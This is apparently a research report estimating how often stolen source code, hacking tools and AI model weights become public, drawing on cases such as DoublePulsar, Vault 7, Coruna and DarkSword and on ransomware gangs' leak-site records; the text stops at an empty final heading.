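In May 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that the Chinese espionage group Buckeye had used Equation Group tools well before the Shadow Brokers released them. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers had not yet appeared, and they released DoublePulsar more than a year later.

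The dates alone rule out the public release as Buckeye's source. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also seemed newer than the published one, since it had code for later versions of Windows. Buckeye never used the control program the Equation Group had built to manage its tools, so it probably had only a few of those tools.

Buckeye may not have stolen anything. Symantec thought the group might have built its own version of the Equation Group's tool from captured network traffic, perhaps recorded during an Equation Group attack. Symantec found less support for the other explanations, that Buckeye had got into a poorly secured Equation Group server or had help from an insider. If Buckeye only reconstructed the tool from its traffic, the case is closer to distilling an AI model than to stealing one.

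Check Point, an Israeli security company, found stronger evidence of copying. Its paper *Jian*, published in February 2021, examined an attack tool used by another Chinese group, APT31. Check Point concluded that APT31 had made the tool in 2014 from an actual sample of EpMe, an Equation Group tool that dated back to at least 2013. It thought APT31 could have captured the sample when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or a network elsewhere that APT31 was watching, or could have taken it by breaking into the Equation Group's own machines. Only the last would be theft in the everyday sense, but all three would give APT31 a copy that the NSA had not meant it to have.

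Check Point says that APT31 used its version from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. Check Point Research's later article, *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021), puts the first use as early as 2014. Both dates are before the Shadow Brokers leaks, so the difference doesn't affect the main finding.

APT31 may have used the tool against Americans. The security team at Lockheed Martin, a US arms manufacturer, reported the attack to Microsoft, and Check Point took this as a hint that the target was American. Lockheed told The Hacker News (2021) only that its team routinely looks for flaws in other companies' software. A source familiar with Lockheed's work said the team had found this flaw at an unnamed third party.

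Symantec recognized DoublePulsar and Check Point recognized EpMe only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without that release, the Chinese tools would have looked like the work of talented Chinese programmers. The researchers published their findings three to seven years after the copying. If similar groups have copied tools that are still secret, outsiders have no originals to compare the copies with.

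### Hacking Team and the CIA's Vault 7

Two other large collections reached the public through people who wanted to expose the owners. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments software for spying on phones and computers. In July 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher took over its Twitter account and posted a link to a 400-gigabyte torrent of its emails, contracts and source code. He later said he objected to the company's work for governments that spied on journalists and dissidents. He is not known to have tried to sell the files.

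The files included methods of attacking Adobe's Flash video player that the company did not know about. Criminals were using them within days, while Adobe hurried to fix the flaws. Other parts of the collection turned up as late as 2020, when the security company Kaspersky found spyware built partly from Hacking Team's published code.

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had fallen out with colleagues and managers, copied the agency's hacking tools in April 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks began publishing the collection, which it called Vault 7, on 7 March 2017. Most of the published material was documentation. WikiLeaks said it was holding back the working attack code, though it later published the source code of two supporting tools. Vault 7 is therefore a partial release by this report's definitions. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing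 child abuse images.

An internal CIA report from October 2017 could only estimate that Schulte stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The agency had not noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it 11 months later. According to the report, the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing. Most victims have worse security than the CIA, so this is some of the best evidence that thefts can go uncounted when the thief publishes nothing.

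### FireEye and Peter Williams

In December 2020 FireEye, an American security company, announced that hackers working for a state had stolen tools it used to test its customers' defences by imitating real attacks. The hackers had got in through the SolarWinds update, like the Russian intelligence officers who read Microsoft's source code, and the US government blamed the same Russian service.

FireEye said it didn't know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. It therefore released more than 300 countermeasures, including rules that let other companies' security software recognize the tools. None of the tools relied on a flaw that software makers didn't already know about, so they were worth less than the NSA's. No public copy has surfaced in the six years since. The countermeasures may have helped by leaving the thieves with little worth publishing.

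Peter Williams, a senior manager at Trenchant, stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops such tools for the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker the same day, CyberScoop reported.

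Williams's contracts promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, while prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. Part of his pay was for supporting the tools after the sale. This gave him a reason to keep them secret, because he could lose that income if they became public and stopped working. The broker also had a reason to keep them secret, at least until it had found enough buyers.

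No public copy of the eight components has been identified. It is possible, though, that some of them have ended up with criminals.

### The iPhone tools of 2025 and 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described a set of tools for breaking into iPhones that had passed through at least three users in a year. Google first saw parts of the set in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using them against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a group of suspected Russian spies put the same tools on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack the phones of selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using the full set on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

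Coruna contained 23 exploits and worked on iPhones with software released between 2019 and the end of 2023. Google could not say how it had changed hands, but suspected a trade in second-hand exploits.

Coruna probably came from the United States. *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), by the security company iVerify, says so outright and adds that somebody leaked or stole the tools and resold them. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Both were anonymous, but they knew the company's iPhone tools. The programmers' comments in the code are also in fluent English.

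The evidence that Williams sold Coruna to the Russians is weaker. He worked at Trenchant at about the right time, and the broker he sold to supplied the Russian government. If Trenchant was the surveillance company in Google's account, its customer could have acquired the tools legitimately and the Russians could have got them through Williams. But nobody has publicly matched the eight components he sold to Coruna's 23 exploits, and he admitted only to selling to the broker. His sales also wouldn't explain how the tools reached Chinese criminals.

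In an interview quoted by Schneier on Security, iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole called Coruna the first example his company had seen of likely US government tools "spinning out of control" and reaching both adversaries and criminals. Something similar happened with EternalBlue in 2017, but it spread after a public release, whereas Coruna seems to have spread through private deals.

A second set of iPhone tools, DarkSword, did become public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reported on 18 March that several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used it since at least November 2025, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One user was the Russian group that had used Coruna. By 23 March somebody had put DarkSword on GitHub. Apple had already fixed the flaws, AppleInsider noted, but anyone who downloaded the files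 could now attack phones without the update. Jungco's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* (2026) put the number of exposed devices in the hundreds of millions.

By July, at least seven unrelated groups were using DarkSword, according to Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026). Some of them had it before the leak, so the count doesn't measure how many got it from GitHub. The earlier users didn't give it up after the leak. A Ukrainian government report in September still listed it among the tools used against Ukrainians (Antoniuk, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*, 2026).

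Leaks like this one are apparently rare. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), analysts at the security company Jamf, wrote that the full source code of such a kit is almost never available outside governments and spyware companies. They gave no count, but their statement is some evidence, because a company that defends phones would want to study any kit it could find.

| Tools | How the copy got out | Who is known to have had it | Public copy |
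|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's EpMe | APT31 copied a sample in 2014 | APT31 | Original released by the Shadow Brokers |
| NSA's DoublePulsar | Buckeye had a version by March 2016 | Buckeye | Original released by the Shadow Brokers |
| NSA collection | Unknown, perhaps around 2013 | The Shadow Brokers | August 2016 to April 2017 |
| Hacking Team | Outside hacker, 2015 | Phineas Fisher | July 2015 |
| CIA's Vault 7 | Employee, April 2016 | WikiLeaks | From March 2017, mostly documents |
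| FireEye | State hackers, 2020 | The thieves | None known |
| Trenchant | Peter Williams, over three years | A Russian broker | None known |
| Coruna | Unclear | Suspected spies, then criminals | Unclear |
| DarkSword | Unclear | Surveillance companies, suspected spies, criminals | GitHub, March 2026 |

The first three rows may overlap, since all the tools in those rows came from the same owner. We also don't know whether anyone stole DarkSword before it reached GitHub, since its early users may have bought it.

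### Why a state might publish what it stole

A spy agency usually has good reason to keep stolen source code secret, but it can gain by publishing a rival's hacking tools. Publishing them deprives the rival of their use and lets past victims search their computers for traces of the same programs. Owners of hacked servers could use the published list to see where to look. The publication also embarrassed the NSA, which had to explain to American companies why it hadn't told them about flaws it knew of in their products.

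Publication can also serve as a warning. The Shadow Brokers appeared while the US government was deciding how to respond to the Russian theft of Democratic Party emails. Snowden suggested that month that Russia was probably responsible for the leak and wanted to show that it could prove American involvement in other attacks. On this reading, Russia released the first archive to deter Washington from retaliating. Such a threat requires publishing enough files to convince the other side that they are real, but not all of them.

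The evidence for this theory is circumstantial, though it fits the timing and explains why the auction was so badly designed. An angry insider could have written the same messages, and some experts thought one had. David Aitel, who used to work at the NSA, said in 2019 that "anything could be true". If Russia did release the tools, the release also hurt Russia, because WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at its Interior Ministry.

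A thief gives up much less by publishing stolen tools once the owner knows about the theft. From August 2016 the NSA had every reason to help Microsoft fix the flaws the tools exploited, so whoever held them could expect them to lose value month by month. Microsoft's update was already a month old when EternalBlue came out. F5's hackers had more to lose by publishing because their theft was still secret.

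### How a private copy gets away from its holder

Hacking tools are unusually hard to keep private because using them can expose them. To break into a computer, an attacker has to send it at least part of the tool, and the target or somebody watching the network may save a copy. Buckeye and APT31 may both have got their copies this way. By contrast, a spy who steals source code or a model's weights can study or run them on his own machines without sending the files to anybody.

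DarkSword may have reached GitHub by the same route. Censys found Russian-language comments in copies based on the leaked files, and Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen such a comment in the version the suspected Russian spies served from hacked Ukrainian websites. Any visitor with the right phone, or a researcher pretending to have one, could have saved those files, so the leak wouldn't have required someone inside a spy agency or surveillance company to steal them.

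Resale is the other obvious route. A tool loses much of its value to a spy once the software maker fixes the flaw it exploits, because the spy wants to get into a particular person's phone and that person may well have updated it. A criminal doesn't need a particular phone. If 5 percent of phones still have the old software, a spy with one target has a 1 in 20 chance of success, but a criminal who lures 100,000 people to a website can attack 5,000 of them. An old exploit can therefore be nearly worthless to its first owner and still worth buying for someone else, who has much less reason to handle it carefully.

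The criminals have used their copies more widely than any spy agency would want. *Эсплойты уровня спецслужб пошли в тираж для охоты за кошельками пользователей Iphone* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that the advertising security company Confiant followed from May to November 2026. The attackers bought ordinary web advertisements that led people in more than 47 countries to pages that tried to break into their iPhones with Coruna, DarkSword and two other kits. They wanted to steal cryptocurrency and passwords. Confiant did not say how many phones the attackers had infected.

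On 12 November one of the groups behind the campaign left a folder open on its own server. It contained part of the group's source code and a record of the changes its programmers had made, with comments in Chinese. Confiant's researchers learned from it that the group had been adapting other people's tools.

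## What separates the thefts that became public from those that did not

Whether a stolen copy becomes public depends mostly on what its holder wants. It also depends on how many people can use the copy, how many already have it and how old it is, though the evidence for these factors is weaker.

The table lists the main thefts from the earlier sections, roughly in order of motive. It leaves out accidental exposures, unauthorized access to hosted models, and cases where no theft has been established. The holder is whoever had the copy before any release. The delay runs from the theft or, if its date is unknown, from the first public sign of it.

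| What the thief took | Holder of the copy | Motive | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Life 2 source code | A fan, then someone he trusted | Curiosity | Public | Two weeks at most |
| Apple's iBoot code | An employee and friends | Apparently not money | Public | About a year |
| Miqu weights | A customer's employee | Enthusiasm, by Mistral's account | Public | Unknown |
| Samsung source code | Lapsus$ | Attention, some money | Public | Unknown |
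| Microsoft source code, 2022 | Lapsus$ | Attention, some money | Public | About a day |
| Nvidia files | Lapsus$ | Attention, some money | Partly public | Days |
| T-Mobile source code | Lapsus$ | Attention, some money | Not public | – |
| GTA V source code | A Lapsus$ member, then several others | Attention, then money | Public | 15 months |
| Hacking Team's tools and emails | Phineas Fisher | Protest | Public | Unknown |
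| CIA tools (Vault 7) | A programmer, then WikiLeaks | Grievance | Partly public | 11 months |
| Yandex source code | An employee | Protest, reportedly | Public | Six months |
| Twitter source code | A former employee, probably | Grievance, probably | Partly public | Unknown |
| GTA VI build | CyberLeek | Protest and money | Public | Three months |
| CD Projekt Red source code | Ransomware group, perhaps a buyer | Extortion | Public | Days, then four months |
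| Electronic Arts source code | Hackers | Resale, then extortion | Public | Six weeks |
| Insomniac files | Rhysida | Extortion | Nearly all public | One week |
| Symantec source code | Unknown, later YamaTough's group | Extortion | Public | About six years |
| Riot Games source code | Hackers, perhaps a buyer | Extortion | Unknown | – |
| Lineage II source code | A hacker, then one buyer | Resale | Private | – |
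| Trenchant's hacking tools | Peter Williams, then a broker | Resale | Private | – |
| Google's AI chip designs | Linwei Ding | Advantage over rivals | Private | – |
| Google's self-driving car files | Anthony Levandowski, perhaps Uber | Advantage over rivals | Private | – |
| Google's intellectual property, 2009 | Hackers in China | Espionage | Private | – |
| Microsoft source code, 2020–21 | Russian intelligence | Espionage | Private | – |
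| F5 source code | An unnamed state | Espionage | Private | – |
| FireEye's tools | State hackers | Espionage | Private | – |
| NSA's EpMe tool | APT31 | Espionage | APT31's copy stayed private | – |
| NSA tool collection | The Shadow Brokers | Disputed | Public | Up to three years |
| Nintendo files | A hacker and acquaintances | Unclear | Public, in batches | Weeks to three years |
| NovelAI weights and code | Unknown | Unclear | Public | About two days |
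| LLaMA weights | One of up to 4,000 recipients | Unclear | Public | A week at most |
| Windows NT 4.0 and 2000 code | Unknown | Unknown | Partly public | Unknown |
| Windows XP and Server 2003 code | Private circles of hackers, reportedly | Unknown | Mostly public | Unknown |
| Cisco source code | A teenager, prosecutors alleged | Unclear | About 2 percent public | Unknown |

### What the holder wants

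People who steal for attention or out of a grievance need to publish what they take, because they can't get an audience or revenge by keeping it private. Lapsus$ released Microsoft's code almost immediately, and Phineas Fisher apparently never looked for a buyer. T-Mobile's stolen code stayed private only because the FBI seized the server that held it.

An extortionist has to keep the stolen files private while the victim decides whether to pay, because that privacy is what the thief is selling. Once the victim has refused, publishing the files makes the thief's next threat more believable. The delay before publication therefore depends largely on how long the thief keeps trying to get paid. The Riot Games thieves broke this pattern by going quiet after their auction. Victims who paid without disclosing it are probably missing from the table, so extortion may end in publication less often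 than these cases suggest.

Sellers who hope to find more buyers need to keep the stolen material secret. The man who bought Lineage II's code and the broker who bought Williams's tools both had businesses to protect. The exception is GTA V's code, which reportedly sold cheaply to several people before somebody gave it away.

Buyers often can't tell whether they are getting anything exclusive. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that code on sale in September 2026 looked much like code from a leak at Mistral that May. If it was the same code, the seller was charging for something other people already had.

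Espionage and theft to gain an advantage over a rival both depend on secrecy throughout. Among the thefts with a suspected state behind them, the Shadow Brokers' release is the only exception, and it is an exception only if Russia was responsible.

No state is known to have stolen a leading AI model, so predictions about what a state would do with one rest on reasoning alone. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model because of the diplomatic consequences. The developer could easily recognize the model, for instance by a secret passphrase built into it. The developer might also tighten its security, preventing a second theft. Banerjee thinks hackers devoted to open source might publish a model on principle but are very unlikely to obtain one.

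This seems reasonable, but a government that had fallen far behind might accept the diplomatic consequences in order to wipe out a rival's commercial lead.

The link between motive and outcome is also partly circular. The people who released NovelAI's model and Twitter's code have never come forward, so outsiders guess their motives from the release. If the same people had kept the files, anyone who discovered the theft might have suspected a competitor or a spy. The extortion cases mostly avoid this problem, because the thieves stated their demands before any release.

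### How usable the copy is

Source code takes work to use, as NTDEV found with Windows Server 2003. Anyone who builds a product from leaked code must also maintain that code, since their copy won't include the owner's later fixes. A finished exploit can be used immediately, and so can model weights if someone has the right hardware and a compatible program.

A thief gets more attention or money from releasing a copy that more people can use. But code of little practical use to strangers sometimes becomes public too, as Twitter's did when somebody posted it.

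For AI models, usability is largely a question of memory, because a computer normally has to hold all the weights while it runs the model. As a rule, the memory required is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each, according to *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026). There are eight bits in a byte, so for a model with 70 billion weights:

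- at 16 bits per weight, 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes;
- at 4 bits per weight, 70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes.

Real figures are somewhat higher. *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) adds 1.1 gigabytes to the 4-bit figure for the scaling numbers that quantization requires. A running model also needs working space. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) measured peak memory use of 142 to 146 gigabytes at 16 bits, and 41 to 43 at 4 bits, for models with 70 and 72 billion weights. Two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each could barely hold the 4-bit version. The middle-sized Miqu file on miqudev's page was about the same size as that version, so a keen hobbyist could run it at home.

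In late July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI let anyone download the weights of Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion of them, 40 times as many as the model in the example. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called it the largest open-weight release at the time. Mistral Large 4, released in October, has 1 trillion weights, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

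Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes. The files take up 1.56 terabytes because some parts use 16 bits (AMD, 2026), which is about 45 times the 35 gigabytes in the example. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each word or piece of a word, but the next piece may need different ones, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors. Users on Hugging Face informally estimated that suitable hardware would cost from about $100,000, for 16 small desktop machines linked together, to $1.5 million, for a larger system. Renting is much cheaper for short periods. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, ran the model on 32 older Nvidia chips at $64 an hour, or about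 $1,500 a day. A criminal gang could pay that rate for a long time, but few hobbyists would.

Hobbyists can also shrink the model, with some loss of quality. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes a 594-gigabyte version that predicts the same next piece of text as the original about 79 percent of the time. Someone else then reduced the size to 441 gigabytes by removing, in most layers, 256 of the 896 specialized parts. That version runs on a single Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory but loses ability in Chinese and Japanese, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF*.

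The developers of vLLM had prepared their program to run Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. If a stolen model had an unusual design, the people who downloaded it would have to write the necessary software without the owner's cooperation.

A model's size therefore limits how many hobbyists would benefit from a public copy, but it does little to limit how many people could post one, because a thief can upload a model without running it. Kimi K3's files are slightly smaller than the 1.67 terabytes that Rhysida published from Insomniac, and would take about a day and a half to upload at 100 megabits per second. A thief who wants grateful fans may find a huge model less tempting, but posting a famous one would still attract plenty of attention.

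### How many people have it

Many of the copies that became public, such as the Half-Life 2 code, the Nintendo files and iBoot, had first passed among several people. The risk of publication grows with the number of holders and with time. Suppose that each holder independently has a 5 percent chance per year of publishing a copy or accidentally leaking it. Over three years, the chance is 14 percent for a single holder, and the chance that at least one of five holders does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent.

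Spy agencies don't fit this simple calculation well. Many people may have worked on F5's code without releasing any of it, because they answer to the same employer and could go to prison for a leak. Those constraints don't always prevent leaks, as one angry programmer exposed the CIA's tools. The number of holders probably matters more among friends, customers and buyers, whom nobody supervises as closely.

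The evidence is lopsided because outsiders usually learn who had a copy only after the code or model becomes public. Some thieves whose copies never became public may have shared them just as widely.

### How old the material is

Thieves who want attention or a ransom have reason to release material while it is fresh. CyberLeek posted its build on the day GTA VI went on sale, when interest was greatest. Insomniac's files included an unfinished game.

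Old material tends to come out because keeping it secret is no longer worth much. By 2020 few people still used Windows XP, so a hacker who released its code gave up little. A hacker also gives up little by releasing an exploit such as EternalBlue once the software's maker has fixed the flaws it uses. Nintendo's files are an exception, since fans valued some of them for their age.

AI models become outdated much faster than source code. Mistral's chief executive considered Miqu old when it leaked, though its main training had finished only four months earlier. NovelAI's model and LLaMA were even newer and leaked within about a week of launch.

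Symantec's code surfaced years after it was stolen, but no stolen model is known to have done so. Banerjee points out that even a leading model's weights aren't worth much to a thief if free models are only a couple of months behind. In that case, a criminal would soon have little to lose by releasing the weights, but a spy agency would still want to hide its break-in.

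## Estimating the share of thefts that end in public release

Of the 34 thefts compared in the previous section, 18 (53 percent) ended with all or most of the material public. Including the five that ended with part of it public raises the share to 68 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate for thefts in general, because outsiders are much more likely to hear of a theft that ends in public release than of one that doesn't.

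### Why quiet thefts are missing from the list

Thousands of people may see a public copy, and the theft becomes known if just one of them tells a journalist. When a thief keeps the copy, outsiders usually learn of the theft only if the owner notices and discloses it. The CIA failed to notice for 11 months. An owner who does notice may prefer to say nothing. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that a hacked AI company may suffer no direct financial or reputational harm if the public never finds out.

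Companies often have no legal duty to report the theft of source code or a model, because breach notification laws mostly cover personal data. Samsung, for example, lost phone code but no personal information in a 2022 theft. Many companies in that position could legally have kept quiet if the thieves had not posted the files.

Britain's figures have the same gap. Victims there don't have to tell the police about a ransomware attack, according to RUSI's *Ransomware attacks hit record level in UK, according to neglected official data*, and the official count comes from reports to the data protection regulator. That count would normally omit a theft of code alone. Publicly listed American companies must disclose attacks that matter to investors, as F5 did, but the rule doesn't apply to most private companies.

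### Correcting for the missing thefts

Suppose that there have been N thefts and that a share p of them ended in public release. Outsiders hear of a fraction a of the public ones and a fraction b of the private ones. These fractions are the detection probabilities. The list of known thefts then contains:

- public thefts: a × p × N
- private thefts: b × (1 − p) × N

Let q be the public share among the known thefts. Dividing the first line by the second gives the ratio of public to private thefts on the list, and N cancels out:

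q / (1 − q) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

If outsiders are ten times as likely to hear of a public theft as of a private one, the ratio on the list is ten times too high. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a)

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 known thefts became public, so q is 60 percent, and that outsiders hear of every public leak, so a is 1. If they hear of half the private thefts, the 40 known private thefts imply a total of 80, and the true share is 60 out of 140, or 43 percent. If they hear of only a tenth, the 40 imply a total of 400, and the true share is 60 out of 460, or 13 percent.

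| Chance of hearing of a private theft (b) | True public share (p) |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 43 percent |
| 20 percent | 23 percent |
| 10 percent | 13 percent |
| 1 percent | 1.5 percent |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured b for source code or weights. If a is slightly below 1, the result changes little. Opera's Presto code was on GitHub for eleven months before it attracted attention, so outsiders probably miss a few public leaks. If they miss a fifth of them, the 13 percent estimate rises to 16 percent.

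The value of b matters far more, and it varies with the kind of thief, because an extortionist has to contact the victim while a spy tries to leave no trace. An average b would be inaccurate for both, so it is better to apply the formula to each kind of thief separately.

### Late releases, clusters and selective lists

The formula assumes that the final outcome of each theft is known, but some copies that are private today will become public later. For example, the release of GTA V's code in December 2023 raised the share of Lapsus$ code thefts that had ended in public release from two in five to three in five.

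One remedy is to measure the share of thefts that led to public release within a period fixed in advance, such as two years, and to count only thefts at least that old. This would leave out the most recent cases, including F5's, which could not be counted until August 2027 at the earliest. It would also classify Symantec's code as private, because the public release came about six years after the theft.

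A second problem is that many leaks come from a few groups. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, ten groups accounted for 71 percent of the victims that ransomware gangs named on their websites in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier, a single campaign by the group Cl0p added about 390 victims, roughly a sixth of that quarter's total.

As with Lapsus$, thefts by one group are not independent evidence. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases a cluster is worth:

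effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases in the cluster, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes tend to be, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical. Lapsus$ accounts for five of the 34 thefts. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, those five count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent cases.

Finally, what a list includes depends on where its compilers look. Journalists often quote the security company Recorded Future's counts of ransomware attacks. SC Media reported that the company employed two interns to search local newspapers and news stations for attacks, for around 15 hours a week. The interns were unlikely to find an attack that no local reporter had covered. The list of 34 has a similar weakness. Games account for eight of the thefts, largely because the games press follows leaks closely, while the theft of an accounting program might not make the news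 at all.

Choosing well-documented cases can greatly affect the estimate. *How Many Ransomware Victims Are Really Out There?* describes a study by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which put the number of ransomware incidents at 3,640 but found detailed information on only 640. Data had leaked in at least 46 percent of those 640. The share is much lower in the criminals' own records.

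### What the gangs' own records contain

A better sample would come from someone who recorded every theft before knowing how it would end. Ransomware gangs do this because they need to track whom they have attacked and who has paid. Most also run a leak site, where they publish the data of victims who refuse to pay. Police, researchers and rival hackers have got into several gangs' systems, so we can compare the number of victims with the number whose data became public.

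The best evidence concerns Hive, which began attacking companies in June 2021. That October, a flaw in Hive's website let the security company Group-IB count Hive's victims. Hive's database listed 312 companies, and another 43 had disappeared from it since September, most likely because they had paid. Hive had put 48 companies on its leak site, or 14 percent of the 355 victims.

That figure came early in the gang's life, and 174 of the 312 companies had entered the database within the previous month, so Hive might still have been negotiating with many of them. But the share seems to have stayed about the same. In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) put the total at more than 1,500 victims, and Breach House's *Hive*, a page on a website that tracks such gangs, lists 208 published ones. That is again about 14 percent, although the FBI may have changed some outcomes by handing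 out decryption keys during the seven months it had spent secretly inside Hive's network.

The FBI also learned that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to its director, Christopher Wray (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

We can use these two numbers to run the formula in the other direction. If 14 percent of victims appear on the leak site, which anyone can see, and outsiders hear of a fifth of the rest, the public share among known cases will be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.2), or 45 percent. That is very close to the 46 percent in ENISA's sample. The match is partly luck, because ENISA looked at many gangs and victims who report to the police don't necessarily tell the public. Still, when the true share is 14 percent, the share among known cases can easily be nearly half.

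Other gangs' records also suggest that they published data from a small share of victims, but the totals are less reliable. *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (BushidoToken, 2022) compares three of these gangs. When Avaddon shut down, it handed over 2,934 decryption keys, each reportedly for one victim, and it had published data from 182 victims. European police linked seven suspects to about 7,000 victims of REvil and an older program, GandCrab, while REvil's leak site listed 288. A screenshot said to come from LockBit's administrator showed 12,125 companies attacked "with varying degrees of success", while LockBit's leak site listed about 800.

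Even the number of LockBit's victims is disputed. In *Lockbit, a study in public health*, Shostack found totals from 1,700 to over 3,000 in statements by government agencies and security companies, and was surprised when the FBI announced that it had 7,000 keys. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation against the gang, reports in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that between June 2022 and February 2024, LockBit's customers built more than 7,000 attacks and at least 2,110 victims negotiated.

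An attack "built" is a copy of the malicious program prepared for a particular target, which it may never reach. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, examines a database stolen from LockBit in 2025, after the police operation, and reports that only 156 of 1,183 builds had led to a break-in. At that rate, the earlier 7,000 builds would have produced about 920 victims. But LockBit named 1,876 victims on its leak site in roughly the same period, so the rate must have been higher then. Nobody can calculate the share of those earlier thefts that ended in public release without knowing the actual rate.

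The 2025 database allows a rougher estimate. Gray and colleagues confirmed 118 victims, and LockBit's leak site named 39 organizations over the same months. Of those 39, 11 had negotiated through the gang's chat system. If only those 11 were among the 118, there were 146 victims in all and LockBit named 27 percent of them. If all 39 were among the 118, it named 33 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because by then LockBit was padding its site with old victims and other gangs' attacks.

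| Gang | Victims | On the leak site | Share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive, to October 2021 | 355 | 48 | 14 percent | Many attacks were less than a month old |
| Hive, to January 2023 | Over 1,500 | 208 | About 14 percent | The FBI was helping victims |
| Avaddon | 2,934 | 182 | 6 percent | The total assumes one key per victim |
| REvil | About 7,000 | 288 | 4 percent | The total includes GandCrab's victims |
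| LockBit, to mid-2022 | 12,125 | About 800 | 7 percent | The total includes failed attacks |
| LockBit, 2024–25 | 118 to 146 | 39 | 27 to 33 percent | The site included recycled victims |

Being named on a leak site doesn't always mean that a victim's data was published. LockBit gave victims a countdown before publishing their data. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) found that 8.5 percent of victims in the countdown stage disappeared from the site before publication, presumably because many had paid. In other cases LockBit seems to have posted only a sample and offered the rest for sale.

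A victim who pays can't be sure the data will stay private either. The National Crime Agency found that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after receiving a ransom. Krebs on Security described a criminal who said he still had data from the American company Change Healthcare, which had reportedly paid another gang to destroy it.

### How ransomware differs from stolen code

In some ransomware attacks, the gang only encrypts the victim's computers and steals nothing. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports suspected data theft in 57 percent of the attacks that Google's investigators handled in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025. If Hive stole data from a similar proportion of its victims, it published data from between 18 and 25 percent of those it stole from, rather than 14 percent.

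Ransomware gangs mostly steal business records and personal data. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), most of the Hive gang's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Such victims have strong reasons to pay, because a hospital needs its computers back and a company that has lost personal data may fear a fine. BushidoToken describes gangs that set the ransom below the likely fine and promise to keep the breach secret from the regulator.

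Extortionists probably publish a larger share of the code they steal than of ordinary business data. A software company can keep working after a thief copies its code, so it gains less by paying a ransom, and the thief may be more likely to publish. Fans may also want the files, as they did with Grand Theft Auto VI, whereas few people would download a school's payroll.

The records are also several years old. Sadayappan and colleagues cite figures from Coveware, a ransomware negotiation firm, showing that the share of victims who pay fell to a record low at the end of 2025. Posts on leak sites rose by almost half that year. If fewer victims pay, gangs will probably publish more of what they steal. However, gangs invent some posts. Investigators who work with BushidoToken have seen gangs claim thefts for which there was no evidence, then publish nothing when the victim refused to pay.

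None of this helps with spies or with employees who move to a competitor, because they don't ask for a ransom.

### Estimating a total from two lists

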